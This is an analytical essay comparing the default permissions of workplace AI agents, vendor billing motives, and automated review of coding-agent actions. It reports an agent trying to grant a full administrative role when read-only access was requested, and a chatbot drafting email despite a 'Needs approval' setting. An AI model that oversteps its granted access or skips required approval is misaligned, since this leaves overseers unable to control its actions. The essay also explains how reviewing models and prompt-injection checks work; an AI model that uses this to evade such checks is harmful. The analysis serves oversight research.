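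If the same is true of agents, a vendor should find it easier to start with strict defaults than to introduce them later. Suppose a finance team has let its agent send payment reminders without approval for a year and has reassigned the employee who used to check them. If the vendor then added an approval prompt, someone would have to read forty emails. Microsoft could face complaints like those about macros if it tightened the defaults of its current agents after customers had come to rely on them.

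These cases provide much less evidence about competition. Zoom had many rivals and acted quickly, while Microsoft, which had long dominated office software, acted slowly. Competition may have sped up Zoom's response, but it also gave Zoom a reason to make joining so easy in the first place. Macros were also harder to restrict than meetings, whoever sold the software, which may partly explain Microsoft's delay. Both cases are well known because a loose default caused trouble and the vendor eventually changed it. A stricter product that lost its customers would be much harder to find. A better test would compare similar products with different defaults, sold at the same time to the same kinds of customer.

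## What workplace agents may do without asking

In late 2026, companies can choose among broadly similar workplace agents with quite different defaults. Anthropic's Claude Tag joins a team's Slack channels. Employees build OpenAI's ChatGPT workspace agents themselves and share them with colleagues in ChatGPT or Slack. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork carries out tasks for one person across Outlook, Teams and the other Microsoft 365 apps. All three can read company documents and write to other systems.

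The table shows what each vendor's documentation says about the settings that apply once the agent is switched on.

| | Claude Tag (December 2026) | ChatGPT workspace agents (April and late 2026) | Copilot Cowork (March 2026 preview and later guides) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach** | Searches all public channels; reaches other business systems once an administrator connects them | Apps and files the builder adds, from those the administrator allows | What the user can already open in Microsoft 365 |
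| **Initiative** | May reply or start work without a mention | In Slack, the builder chooses between every message and mentions only | Works on tasks the user describes |
| **Authority** | Automated review of each action | Asks a person before write actions; the builder can turn this off | Asks the user before sensitive actions; the user can skip similar prompts for one conversation |
| **Identity** | Its own accounts in channels, the user's account in private messages | The user's account or a shared one; always shared in Slack | The user's own permissions |

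Suppose the finance team from earlier asks each agent to email reminders about forty late invoices. Copilot Cowork would show the user an email and wait for them to click "Send". A ChatGPT workspace agent would also ask, unless the colleague who built it had set it not to. Claude Tag would send the reminders if an administrator had given it an email connection that can send and the automated reviewer didn't block them.

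### Reading messages and files

Claude Tag starts with no access of its own to a customer's outside systems, according to Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*. But Anthropic says the agent can, by default, search every public Slack channel in the workspace, including channels nobody has added it to. It can't search private channels, and it can read a channel's full history only after joining.

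Anthropic compares this to a person searching Slack by keyword. An employee could find the same messages, but few would think to look through hundreds of channels before answering a question. Wide search also helps an attacker, because an instruction planted in any public channel might turn up in the results.

In July 2026 customers could not narrow the search. By December an administrator with the top-level Owner role could limit it to channels the agent had joined, but nobody could turn it off completely. The wider search remained the default. Anthropic says most organisations can keep that setting because the agent's answers may otherwise miss context.

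Anthropic is more careful about people outside the customer's company. Claude Tag is off by default in any channel that includes a guest. In July, customers could not turn it on in Slack Connect channels, which two companies share, but by December they could. Once it is on, people from the other company can give the agent work and use any connector attached directly to that channel. If a finance team shared a channel with one client and attached its accounting connector there, that client could ask what other clients owed. Anthropic reduces the risk by withholding workspace search and all inherited connections in these channels, and it tells administrators to check what they have attached before turning the agent on.

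Some smaller changes between July and December went in opposite directions:

- **Blocking channels by name.** In July anyone could invite the agent into a public channel, and no list could prevent it. Administrators can now block up to 50 name patterns, such as any name containing "confidential".
- **Reading people who may not use it.** A company can restrict who may give Claude Tag work. In July the agent couldn't see what a restricted person wrote in a colleague's thread. It can now read those replies as context, though Anthropic says it doesn't act on them.

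About once a week, Claude Tag sends the person who connected the workspace a private message suggesting more public channels to add it to. The messages continue until that person tells it to stop. Anthropic bills channel work by usage, so it has a direct financial interest in the agent being added to more channels.

OpenAI leaves more of these choices to the person who builds the agent. The builder picks from the apps the administrator has allowed, and can limit what the agent may do with each one by describing the limit in ordinary language. The software turns the description into a rule for the builder to check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* gives examples of an agent that may email only one company's addresses and one that may read only a single document. A rule that allowed email only to listed customers would stop the agent from forwarding the customer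 list to a stranger, but not from sending one customer's balance to another.

These rules also apply only to what the agent requests. OpenAI warns that even if a builder forbids the agent to search email for the word "confidential", another search could still return an email containing that word.

Copilot Cowork connects to the user's email, calendar, chats and files and, according to Microsoft's *Application card*, operates within that user's existing permissions. Unlike Claude Tag in a channel, it can therefore read the user's mailbox without anyone setting up a connector.

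### Speaking and starting work unasked

Anthropic's early descriptions of when Claude Tag would act without being asked were inconsistent. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), the 23 June launch announcement, said the agent would take initiative if the customer enabled "ambient" behaviour. *Best practices for using @Claude* said that by default it responded when tagged and didn't act on its own unless told to. But Anthropic's technical documentation from June said it might answer a message that didn't mention it. In July, *Control when Claude Tag responds* called the agent an ambient presence in the channel and said a mention guaranteed a response but wasn't required for one. A customer who had read only the launch material would have expected a stricter default than the documentation described.

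On 13 August Anthropic gave the agent more initiative by letting Claude decide for itself whether to respond to new messages. Until then, a small classifier had made that decision, looking at each message separately. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) explains that Claude uses the channel's recent conversation, its own memory and any standing instructions to decide. Claude can reply, start longer work in a new thread, pass the message to work already under way, or stay silent.

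In the announcement's example, two engineers are looking into the same bug. One posts a theory and the other posts evidence, but neither asks for help. The old classifier would have ignored both messages, but Claude now connects them, opens a thread and starts investigating, with the same tools and permissions as when someone tags it. In the finance channel, two people complaining about late payments might also prompt it to start work.

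Anthropic says the change made the agent roughly 30% better at judging when to respond, but it doesn't give the error rate before or after. It made the update available across Claude Tag at once. It doesn't count the extra context towards customers' usage limits, so for now it is paying for the improvement itself.

The same update added ways to keep the agent quiet. Claude stops following a channel closely if it repeatedly has nothing to add. Any channel member can also turn off "Respond automatically", which is on by default. This gives the people Claude interrupts an unusual degree of control, since most of Claude Tag's other controls belong to administrators.

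Not every vendor chose this default. Adapt, a smaller company, also sells an agent that can reply in Slack without a mention, but Matthew Wang of Adapt writes that every channel starts in mention-only mode and that users can describe when else the agent should join in. OpenAI's agent can be set to reply to every message in a connected Slack channel or only to mentions.

UC Today's *Claude Tag Lands in Slack* notes that Claude Tag competes for the same channels as Slackbot and Agentforce, which belong to Slack's owner, Salesforce. It argues that whichever agent becomes the default presence in a channel will gain context and habits that make it hard to displace. In Anderson's terms, these are switching costs, and they give vendors a reason to have their agents join in early and often.

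### Sending, editing and deleting

The three products differ most in how they treat actions that change something. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user to approve an action. Claude Tag runs on the same software but replaces those prompts with automated review, according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag for Claude Code users*.

Anthropic calls the reviewer a permission checker and runs it on a model called Claude Sonnet 5. If a customer turns that model off, the checker blocks actions it would otherwise have allowed, which is the safer way to fail. Administrators can also approve kinds of action in advance by describing them in a plain sentence, and the checker then no longer stops those actions. For example, an administrator could write that sending payment reminders from the finance channel is normal, approved work. That rule would save a lot of trouble on most days, but it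 would also let the reminders go out unchecked if the agent had the wrong list of customers. Anthropic advises keeping each rule narrow. Each channel can have up to 50 rules of its own, plus those it inherits from the workspace and the organisation.

In June, Anthropic said it planned to let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening what the agent may do. Its December documentation mentions permission requests that guests can't approve, so the agent does ask people for permission in some cases. But it doesn't normally ask a person whether to send an email.

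OpenAI's default is stricter. Its *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), current as of 29 April, says that actions that write to another system require human approval unless the builder changes this. OpenAI's help page from later in the year still lists "Always ask" as the default. For some apps, the builder can choose "Never ask" or set different rules for different actions.

The builder's choice applies to everyone who uses the agent, and a colleague who opens a shared agent may not know that its builder chose "Never ask". Scheduled work gives builders a strong reason to choose that setting, because an agent that runs at six in the morning may otherwise have to wait hours for somebody to click "approve". OpenAI also now lets an agent's owner allow individual colleagues or whole groups to edit it and publish new versions, although only the owner can add or update its apps while it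 is connected to Slack.

Copilot Cowork began with the most detailed list of actions that need approval. On 30 March 2026, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026) announced the agent to customers in an early-access programme. It said that Cowork would need explicit approval before:

- sending emails or Teams messages
- scheduling, declining or rescheduling meetings
- editing or moving files.

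Microsoft's later guides describe the same kind of prompt before the agent sends an email, posts in Teams or modifies a file, so asking first still seems to be the default. Some prompts show the whole draft, and those for riskier actions include a risk level. Microsoft has also added an approval card for mail rules that spells out what a new rule would do. The extra care is sensible because a bad forwarding rule could keep leaking messages long after the task is finished.

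However, users can skip some of the prompts. By April, a guide from Microsoft (2026) included an "Approve & Remember" button, which let the agent take similar actions for the rest of the conversation without asking. In Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, the option is called "Don't ask again" and sits in a menu beside the main button, but it still lasts for only one conversation. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* shows only approve and cancel, so the option may depend on the version.

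With forty invoices, a user who checked the first reminder and then chose "Don't ask again" would presumably never see the other thirty-nine. That is still safer than a permanent "always allow", because the agent has to ask again next month. This requirement also partly addresses Wang and colleagues' complaint that agents' permissions only widen.

Microsoft isn't equally strict in all its products. Another of its tools, Copilot Studio, lets customers build their own agents. In September, a Microsoft roadmap entry (2026) described a feature still in development that would let builders require human approval for particular actions, such as sending emails or processing payments. Builders would set this separately for each tool and each agent. Human approval therefore appears to be something builders add to these agents, whereas OpenAI's builders have to remove it.

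Differences between AI models probably don't explain why Cowork asks and Claude Tag usually doesn't. Microsoft's March notice says that Cowork relies on Anthropic as a supplier. The two products may not use the same model, but Anthropic's technology supports both an agent that asks a person and one that asks another model. Each vendor chose its default when it designed the product.

### Whose account the agent uses

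When Anthropic launched Claude Tag, it presented the separation between channels and personal accounts as a safety feature. In its June post on agent identity, Anthropic said that a shared channel could never give access to someone's private documents, because no personal credentials were involved. According to the launch-period guide, users' own email and calendar connections worked in private messages "and only there".

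That changed within about three months. Claude can now use a person's own connectors for a task that person requests in a channel, a change that *Claude Tag*, a page of notes on the product, dates to September 2026. Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* says the feature was available to a limited number of organisations, and that Claude asks before using a connector, in a prompt only that person can see. The person can refuse, allow the work but review every result before it appears in the channel, or allow Claude to post results directly unless they look sensitive. The person can also save either kind of permission for all future tasks in every channel.

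The change is convenient for somebody arranging a meeting in a channel, who will want the agent to see their calendar. Other people in the channel can't use the connectors, and Claude asks before it first uses them. But the original promise depended on personal data being out of reach, and that data's protection now depends on Claude judging correctly what is sensitive and on people reading the permission prompt. Anthropic also says it designed Claude to treat other people's messages in the thread as information and not as instructions, a distinction that agents fail to make when prompt injection succeeds.

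On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, an Owner can tighten or loosen this setting for the company's staff. The Owner can require employees to review every result before it is posted, or choose "Share without review", which removes their option to review results first.

OpenAI's agents can work through each user's own account in ChatGPT, but they need shared connections in Slack. This is because Slack can't pause a task while each person signs in, according to OpenAI's security overview. The company recommends a separate service account for the agent, but a builder can use a personal account instead. OpenAI warns that other people may then be able to read the builder's data or act as the builder.

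The risk grows when a builder combines several loose settings. For example, a finance manager could connect an agent to her own mailbox, set it to "Never ask" and add it to a busy Slack channel, where it responds to every message. Anyone in the channel could then trigger an email in her name, perhaps without meaning to. OpenAI's defaults wouldn't produce this, and administrators can stop staff from publishing agents with personal connections, but the documentation shows that a builder with the right permissions could set it up.

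### Two surveys of agent permissions

Vendors' documentation describes how a product should behave, and two groups of researchers have examined what commercial agents offer in practice. Michael and Roesner, whose complaint about constant prompts was mentioned earlier, tested five products: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork (a different product from Microsoft's), and OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT and ChatGPT agent mode. They checked which permissions users could set in each, and gave the agents tasks to see how they applied those settings.

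ChatGPT had one of the strictest approval arrangements and one of the loosest, depending on the mode. Its ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. Its agent mode, which controls a web browser on a remote computer, had no such settings and opened Gmail without asking, although the chat mode needed permission to do so.

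The Claude chatbot didn't always do what its settings implied. With email drafts set to "Needs approval", it created a draft without asking. The software had marked the action as not requiring approval, according to the browser's log. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. A user who had chosen that setting would reasonably have expected a prompt, although an unsent draft does little harm and the request probably did imply permission. In Claude Cowork, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw an old session's access to a folder.

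This part of the study covers only two companies over a few weeks, and agents don't always behave the same way twice. It also doesn't include any of the three office products compared above. Still, it gives reason to be cautious about the table, since an agent's behavior may not match its documented default.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems that researchers and developers had proposed between 2024 and 2026. They found 30 by following citations from influential papers, then dropped nine that didn't fit. Twelve of the 21 tried to reduce the work of setting permissions, for example by letting people write rules in ordinary language or by predicting what they would want. Eleven expressed the rules in a precise formal language, and twelve enforced them without relying on an AI model's judgement, but no system did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw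 a permission later, whereas most of the commercial agents did. Vendors therefore can't adopt a finished solution from the research, though they could borrow useful parts.

The other survey, by Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang, covered 18 commercial web agents and appeared at a human-computer interaction conference in April 2026. As Michael and Roesner summarise it, the survey found that permissions were often too coarse and that options for withdrawing them were missing or deceptive. It also found that agents received broader access than people had approved in a prompt. For example, someone might think they were letting an agent read one email when they had connected their whole mailbox.

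### Kind of setting or market position?

Vendors generally give their agents more freedom to read than to write. Claude Tag searches all public channels and Cowork can use a user's whole mailbox, but Microsoft and OpenAI both require approval by default before their agents send anything. A possible reason, based on the economic models, is that wide reading makes an agent's answers noticeably better during a trial. The risk that the agent will pick up a planted instruction or repeat something private is hard to see, whereas an email to the wrong customer is easy to notice.

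Claude Tag doesn't fit this pattern, since no person routinely approves what it writes. Its customers make more of the decision in advance, when an administrator chooses which systems it can write to. One likely reason is that the agent belongs to a whole channel and often works after people have logged off, so it isn't obvious who should answer an approval prompt. Cowork works for one person, so it's clear whom to ask. Anthropic and OpenAI also each allow their shared agents more freedom than their chat products. Anthropic's chatbot normally asks its user for approval, while Claude Tag normally doesn't. ChatGPT's chat mode offered no way to turn approval off in June, whereas OpenAI's workspace agents do offer one. But OpenAI made "Always ask" the default for agents that whole teams share, so a shared agent can ask for approval by default.

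Market position explains less of the difference between vendors. If challengers loosen their defaults more than leaders do, Microsoft should be stricter than Anthropic, and it is. But OpenAI, which like Anthropic owns no office suite or chat platform, has a default for writing close to Microsoft's. Adapt is much smaller than any of them and has the strictest stated default for replying in Slack. Four vendors are too few to establish a pattern, especially when only Microsoft owns the software its agent works in. Microsoft's strictness could come from being the market leader, from having so many customers to lose, or from the design of this one product.

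The changes over time only partly support the claim that competition loosens defaults. Anthropic made several new kinds of access possible between June and December, but left Slack Connect off until a customer turns it on and made personal connectors depend on a prompt. The clearest loosening of a default was the August update that lets Claude Tag start work nobody has asked for. It came seven weeks after launch, when several agents were competing for the same channels. But Anthropic had also just replaced a classifier that read one message at a time with a model that could follow the conversation, and a vendor with no competitors might have given the better model more freedom too.

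## Whether agents are switched on by default

An agent's approval settings matter only once somebody has turned the agent on. Vendors are hard to compare on this point because their products differ in many other ways. A better comparison is between the defaults one vendor sets for different customers, regions or dates. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub have varied their defaults since late 2025, and each has reversed one default.

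### Copilot Cowork before and after billing

Microsoft released Copilot Cowork to Frontier, its early-access programme, in March 2026. The agent was on by default for eligible organisations. Microsoft told administrators that they didn't need to do anything, and employees with the right licence could install it themselves. In the European Union, however, Cowork stayed off until an administrator enabled it. Microsoft attributed this to its EU Data Boundary, a commitment about keeping European customers' data in Europe.

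Cowork went on general sale on 16 June with a different default. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026), it is off until an administrator turns it on, and the administrator decides who may use it. The reason for the change could be the product's maturity, safety or billing.

The software's maturity is the least convincing explanation for the apparent tightening. Vendors usually keep unfinished software off and turn it on when it is ready, and Microsoft did the opposite. But the organisations in Frontier had volunteered to try unfinished software, whereas the June default applied to every customer with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. This wider audience may explain some of the apparent tightening.

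Safety is a more plausible reason for the new default. A general release reaches organisations with weaker security, and Cowork didn't yet support data loss prevention, which stops sensitive information from leaving a company. But Microsoft didn't give safety as its reason. It advertised Cowork as more secure than other products, and it listed the new default under cost management, next to spending limits and usage alerts.

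Billing best explains the details. From June, Microsoft charged for each task according to the AI model, the information retrieved, the tools used and the running time. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing*, notes that customers paid this on top of the licence. Microsoft said the question it heard most often was how to budget for Cowork. Organisations already using the agent had until 1 July to set up usage-based billing or lose access, according to Microsoft's *Cowork in Frontier*. Some of them had been using Cowork for three months. Their access probably would not have depended on agreeing to pay if safety had been the reason.

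One smaller setting does look cautious. Cowork can browse the web through Microsoft's Edge browser only after an administrator enables it, even in Frontier, according to Microsoft's *(Updated) Copilot Cowork generally available today* (2026). Leaving browsing off reduces the risk that the agent will follow instructions planted in web pages, but Microsoft may have left it off simply because the feature was very new.

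Microsoft tightened Cowork's default while competing directly with Anthropic, which also supplied the models Cowork ran on. In its June announcement, Microsoft said Cowork cost 30–40% less per prompt than Claude Cowork, based on 125 test runs by its own staff. This suggests that competition doesn't always make vendors more permissive. Getting customers' consent to an unpredictable bill seems to have mattered more to Microsoft than leaving the agent on for everybody.

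### GitHub's reversal

GitHub hosts software projects and sells a coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. Some Copilot features only answer questions, while others are agents that edit files and run commands. A large customer has an enterprise account containing several organisations, such as departments or subsidiaries. Administrators at both levels control features through policies, and GitHub has to decide what happens when no administrator has set one.

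| Date | Change | If the administrator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2025 | Administrators get a policy for agent mode | Agent mode stays on |
| 4 November 2025 | GitHub corrects how unconfigured policies work | Features are off in the enterprise's organisations |
| 26 August to 1 September 2026 | A default policy for AI models takes effect | New models are on, with two exceptions |
| From 22 October 2026, as announced | A default policy for features takes effect | Unconfigured features turn on |

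Copilot's agent mode works through a task inside a developer's code editor. The mode had been on for all users before GitHub (2025) gave administrators a policy for turning it off. GitHub set the new policy to "Enabled", which kept agent mode on, to avoid disrupting anyone's work.

The next day, GitHub announced a stricter change. If an enterprise's administrators had left a policy unconfigured, GitHub would now disable the feature in that enterprise's organisations, which could not turn it on themselves. GitHub described this as a return to the behaviour it had always intended, with features restricted unless an enterprise administrator deliberately allowed them. Organisations that had already enabled a feature kept it, again to avoid disruption, so early permissive settings survived both changes.

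In 2026, GitHub began turning on new AI models by default for business accounts, whose administrators previously had to enable each one by hand. Under the policy in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, GitHub turns on each new model once it becomes generally available, unless an administrator objects. Customers had 28 days to opt out, and GitHub kept any choice an administrator had already made about a particular model.

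A similar policy for features followed. *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, a guide for administrators by the consultancy Convective, cites a GitHub notice of 24 September and reports that features nobody had configured would start turning on for business and enterprise customers on 22 October. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) gives the same date and says the change covers generally available features. GitHub's documentation confirms the policy but not the date. On 25 October, it still said the policy would become active "soon", so either the rollout was late or GitHub hadn't updated the page.

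Within a year, GitHub went from requiring administrators to turn on new models to enabling them unless an administrator opted out. This is the clearest loosening of an availability default among these products. It also fits the claim that competition loosens defaults, since a coding assistant looks worse if its newest models are switched off at release.

GitHub's stated reason is that users get the latest features and models without an administrator having to act. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* reports that GitHub is withdrawing ten models between 16 November and 18 December 2026. Their replacements are on by default, but administrators who turned that default off have to enable them. GitHub's reason therefore has some merit, because when models are replaced this often, a strict default can leave developers relying on one that is about to be withdrawn.

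Administrators can opt out for a whole enterprise or, as GitHub suggests, only for organisations with stricter compliance requirements. But if small firms respond to these settings as Swiss firms did to default electricity tariffs, most will keep GitHub's default.

GitHub says in *Global model policy generally available* that it is considering replacing the model default by requiring each customer to choose explicitly. That would be fairer, and it would also show what administrators want. If most chose "on", GitHub could reasonably say that its default had matched their wishes.

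#### The two exceptions

GitHub leaves two groups of models off by default. One is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The other is models that its data retention agreement doesn't cover, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The second exception resembles Microsoft's treatment of the European Union. In both cases the vendor asks customers before a product changes where their data goes or who keeps it. Customers can check these terms in a contract, unlike an agent's error rate, and some evidently care about them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Fable's data retention issues among the reasons Anthropic struggled in the third quarter.

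#### Models, features and permissions

Turning on a new model is a fairly small change. It lets developers select the model, but doesn't give their agents access to more systems or remove any approval prompts. Turning on a feature can matter more, because the feature may itself be an agent.

GitHub treats an agent's authority as a separate setting. In October, GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available. This feature automatically reviews an agent's requests to run a command, use a file or open a web address. It allows requests that are clearly safe and leaves the rest to the user. Users can also choose to approve requests manually or allow everything. In GitHub's command-line tool, users have to select the assisted mode, so its availability alone doesn't loosen the agent's authority.

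A vendor can also make an agent more widely available by bundling it with another feature. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that it would combine its cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers, with Copilot's chat on its website and phone app. *Copilot-Umbau* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one policy will replace three and that GitHub will keep the chat data permanently. A company that wanted only the chat might have to accept the agent too, although enterprises can still block the agent from their own code.

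If someone has Copilot licences from two organisations in the same enterprise and those organisations set different policies, the less restrictive policy usually applies. A permissive organisation can therefore loosen the settings for people who also have a licence from a stricter one.

### Large customers and small ones

GitHub has also set different defaults for businesses and individuals. According to an earlier version of its documentation, GitHub turned off its coding agent and other companies' connectors by default for people with a licence from an enterprise. Owners of personal accounts originally had to enable the agent for their own projects, but GitHub later turned it on in all of them and let owners block it.

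Businesses have more code to protect and more bargaining power, which may explain why they got the stricter setting. Individuals are also easier to win over by switching a feature on for them. But this arrangement gives the most protection to customers who have administrators to look after them. Zoom's new defaults in 2020 instead gave more protection to customers without administrators.

OpenAI may make a similar distinction between its plans. At launch, it left ChatGPT workspace agents off by default for its Enterprise plan. Its guide also covers the Business plan, which smaller companies use, but doesn't give a default for it. The omission could mean that Business customers got the agents automatically, but it is weak evidence.

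Enterprise customers, at least, have to turn on several settings before they can use agents. Before a finance team could ask a workspace agent about late invoices in Slack, an administrator would have to enable agents and then enable the Slack bot for the right employees. A Slack administrator might also need to approve the bot. Someone with permission to build agents would then have to create one and add it to the team's channel. Each step gives the company a chance to refuse, but also gives a competitor with a simpler setup an advantage in a product trial.

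### Stated reasons and possible motives

Vendors mostly attribute these defaults to convenience, cost or data rules. These explanations may be true and still leave out the main reason. Most of the evidence about agents comes from announcements that companies wrote for their customers, rather than from internal emails like those that Microsoft's browser trial made public.

Free use is a little more evidence of what vendors want. Microsoft charged no usage fees for Cowork during the eleven-week preview, and extended the free use to 1 July for organisations that had already used the agent. It then announced that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were using Cowork. Microsoft didn't define "using", so a company might count if only a few employees had tried it. Still, having the agent on by default would have helped produce that figure.

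GitHub gave existing Copilot customers extra AI credits until the end of August 2026, the same week its default policy for models took effect. It planned to move automatic code reviews from the "Lite" effort level to "Balanced" a month later. Cornelißen warned that one of the autumn's changes would quietly cost customers money. GitHub may have planned this sequence to get customers used to Copilot and then earn more from them, but the timing could also be a coincidence, since GitHub changes its products every few weeks.

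Usage-based billing can give a vendor reason to leave agents off by default or to switch them on. Before customers have agreed to pay, the vendor risks complaints if an agent runs up a bill, which is probably why Microsoft left Cowork off. Once they have agreed, the vendor earns more when they use more, so it has a reason to switch on additional features. GitHub's customers already had a billing arrangement when GitHub changed its defaults.

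This makes it harder to attribute the defaults to competition, because a monopolist that charged by usage would also want its features on, as in the two-vendor game when the market could grow. The evidence for competition as the cause would be stronger if GitHub had changed its defaults soon after losing customers to a competitor, or only for the products facing the most competition. GitHub's notices don't mention either.

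### Anthropic's safety policy and prospectus

Anthropic has made the most explicit connection between competition and caution. Early in 2026 it narrowed the conditions for delaying a model that could cause a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic now promises such delays "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This closely matches the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team that is far ahead can be careful and still win. But the policy is about developing and releasing dangerous models, so it doesn't show that Anthropic sets Claude Tag's defaults the same way.

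Around the same time, Anthropic lost a major customer because it refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic's app also rose to the top of Apple's download charts, which suggests that some consumers liked its refusal. Neither reaction is strong evidence of how an ordinary company would choose an agent for its finance team. But the government's response shows that a buyer can punish a vendor for its restrictions, which the optimistic view of business customers tends to overlook.

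Anthropic discussed the dispute in the prospectus it filed in October for its planned share sale, warning that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also told investors that AI systems increasingly take important actions "with less human oversight", and called its safeguards "incomplete" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to list every danger they can think of. The warnings are evidence that Anthropic knows about a risk, but not that competition caused it.

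Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September. By the usual definition, this means that customers who were already paying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. The figure covers everything Anthropic sells, including software developers' access to its models, so it doesn't measure the effect of any default. But growth like this adds to Anthropic's incentive to get its agents into more channels and connect them to more systems.

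About 250 customers each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic over the previous year. Customers that large can review the settings and insist on changes, and losing one would be expensive. They may therefore get Anthropic to offer stricter controls, as it did for Claude Tag between July and December, while smaller customers keep the defaults.

Anthropic also has some legal freedom to put safety ahead of sales. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated public purpose. After the share sale, a company controlled by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Outside investors would therefore struggle to make Anthropic loosen a default to speed up growth, and they couldn't make it tighten one either.

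## Tests of human approval against automated review

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave their coding agents a reviewing model that can approve actions in place of the user, and Anthropic made its reviewing model the default. This default is more permissive than the one it replaced because the agent can act without asking a person. But Anthropic says it is also safer, and has published a comparison of its reviewing model with more than a thousand people. If Anthropic is right, the old approval prompts protected very few users, and even a vendor without competitors would have had good reason to drop them.

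### From prompts to reviewing models

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required user approval before every file edit and command. Users who tired of this could turn off all the checks with a setting that had "dangerously" in its name. On 24 March, Anthropic announced an alternative, auto mode, which uses automated review (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). The company released it to Team plan customers as a research preview, and still advised them to run it in isolated environments.

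OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, about a month later. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that Codex users had faced a similar choice between a mode that often stopped for approval and one with no enforced limits.

Anthropic opened auto mode to all Claude Code users in July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People who had already chosen a different default kept it, though some got a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on these plans for the computing used by the reviews. Shavit and colleagues had feared that this cost would tempt companies to cut monitoring.

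Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. According to Anthropic's current documentation, new sessions in the terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, including Enterprise. Sessions still start with manual approval for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again starting with the Pro, Max and Team plans. OpenAI has been slower to change its default. According to its *Agent approvals & security*, Codex sends approval requests to the user unless somebody selects Auto-review.

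### How each system decides

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company describes three steps:

1. The software allows actions that only read or search, along with anything the user's own rules permit. It suspends very broad rules, such as one allowing any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
2. It allows edits to files in the project folder, which developers can inspect and undo later.
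3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewing model. The model first gives a quick yes or no, and reasons at length only if its first answer was to block.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which makes it harder for planted text to mislead both models at once, a risk that worried Wang and colleagues. But without those pages and files, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up a detail, such as a job number, or made it up. Another check scans incoming material for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

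Anthropic tuned the reviewer mainly to catch mistakes and "overeager" actions, in which the agent is trying to help but does more than the user wanted. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, which auto mode blocked.

Codex relies more on a sandbox. On a user's own computer, its default settings let it write only in the current project and block network access. Actions within those limits need no review. When an action would exceed them, a second agent judges the risk. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, and it refuses critical ones. A high-risk action needs clear enough permission from the user. If the review breaks down, the action doesn't run.

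Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three, consistent with OpenAI's estimate that Auto-review stops for people about 200 times less often.

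### How people answer the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99%.

Anthropic contrasts this with how users respond to the plans Claude presents before starting a task. Users reject 39% of those plans, so they clearly read some of what an agent shows them. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how many dangers they overlook.

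Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off its checks at some point or told it to stop asking about a kind of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One had given Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself with no restrictions.

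The August default loosened the settings of users who had been approving each action. Automated review is stricter for users who had turned the checks off, and the one-time prompt invited some of them to accept tighter settings.

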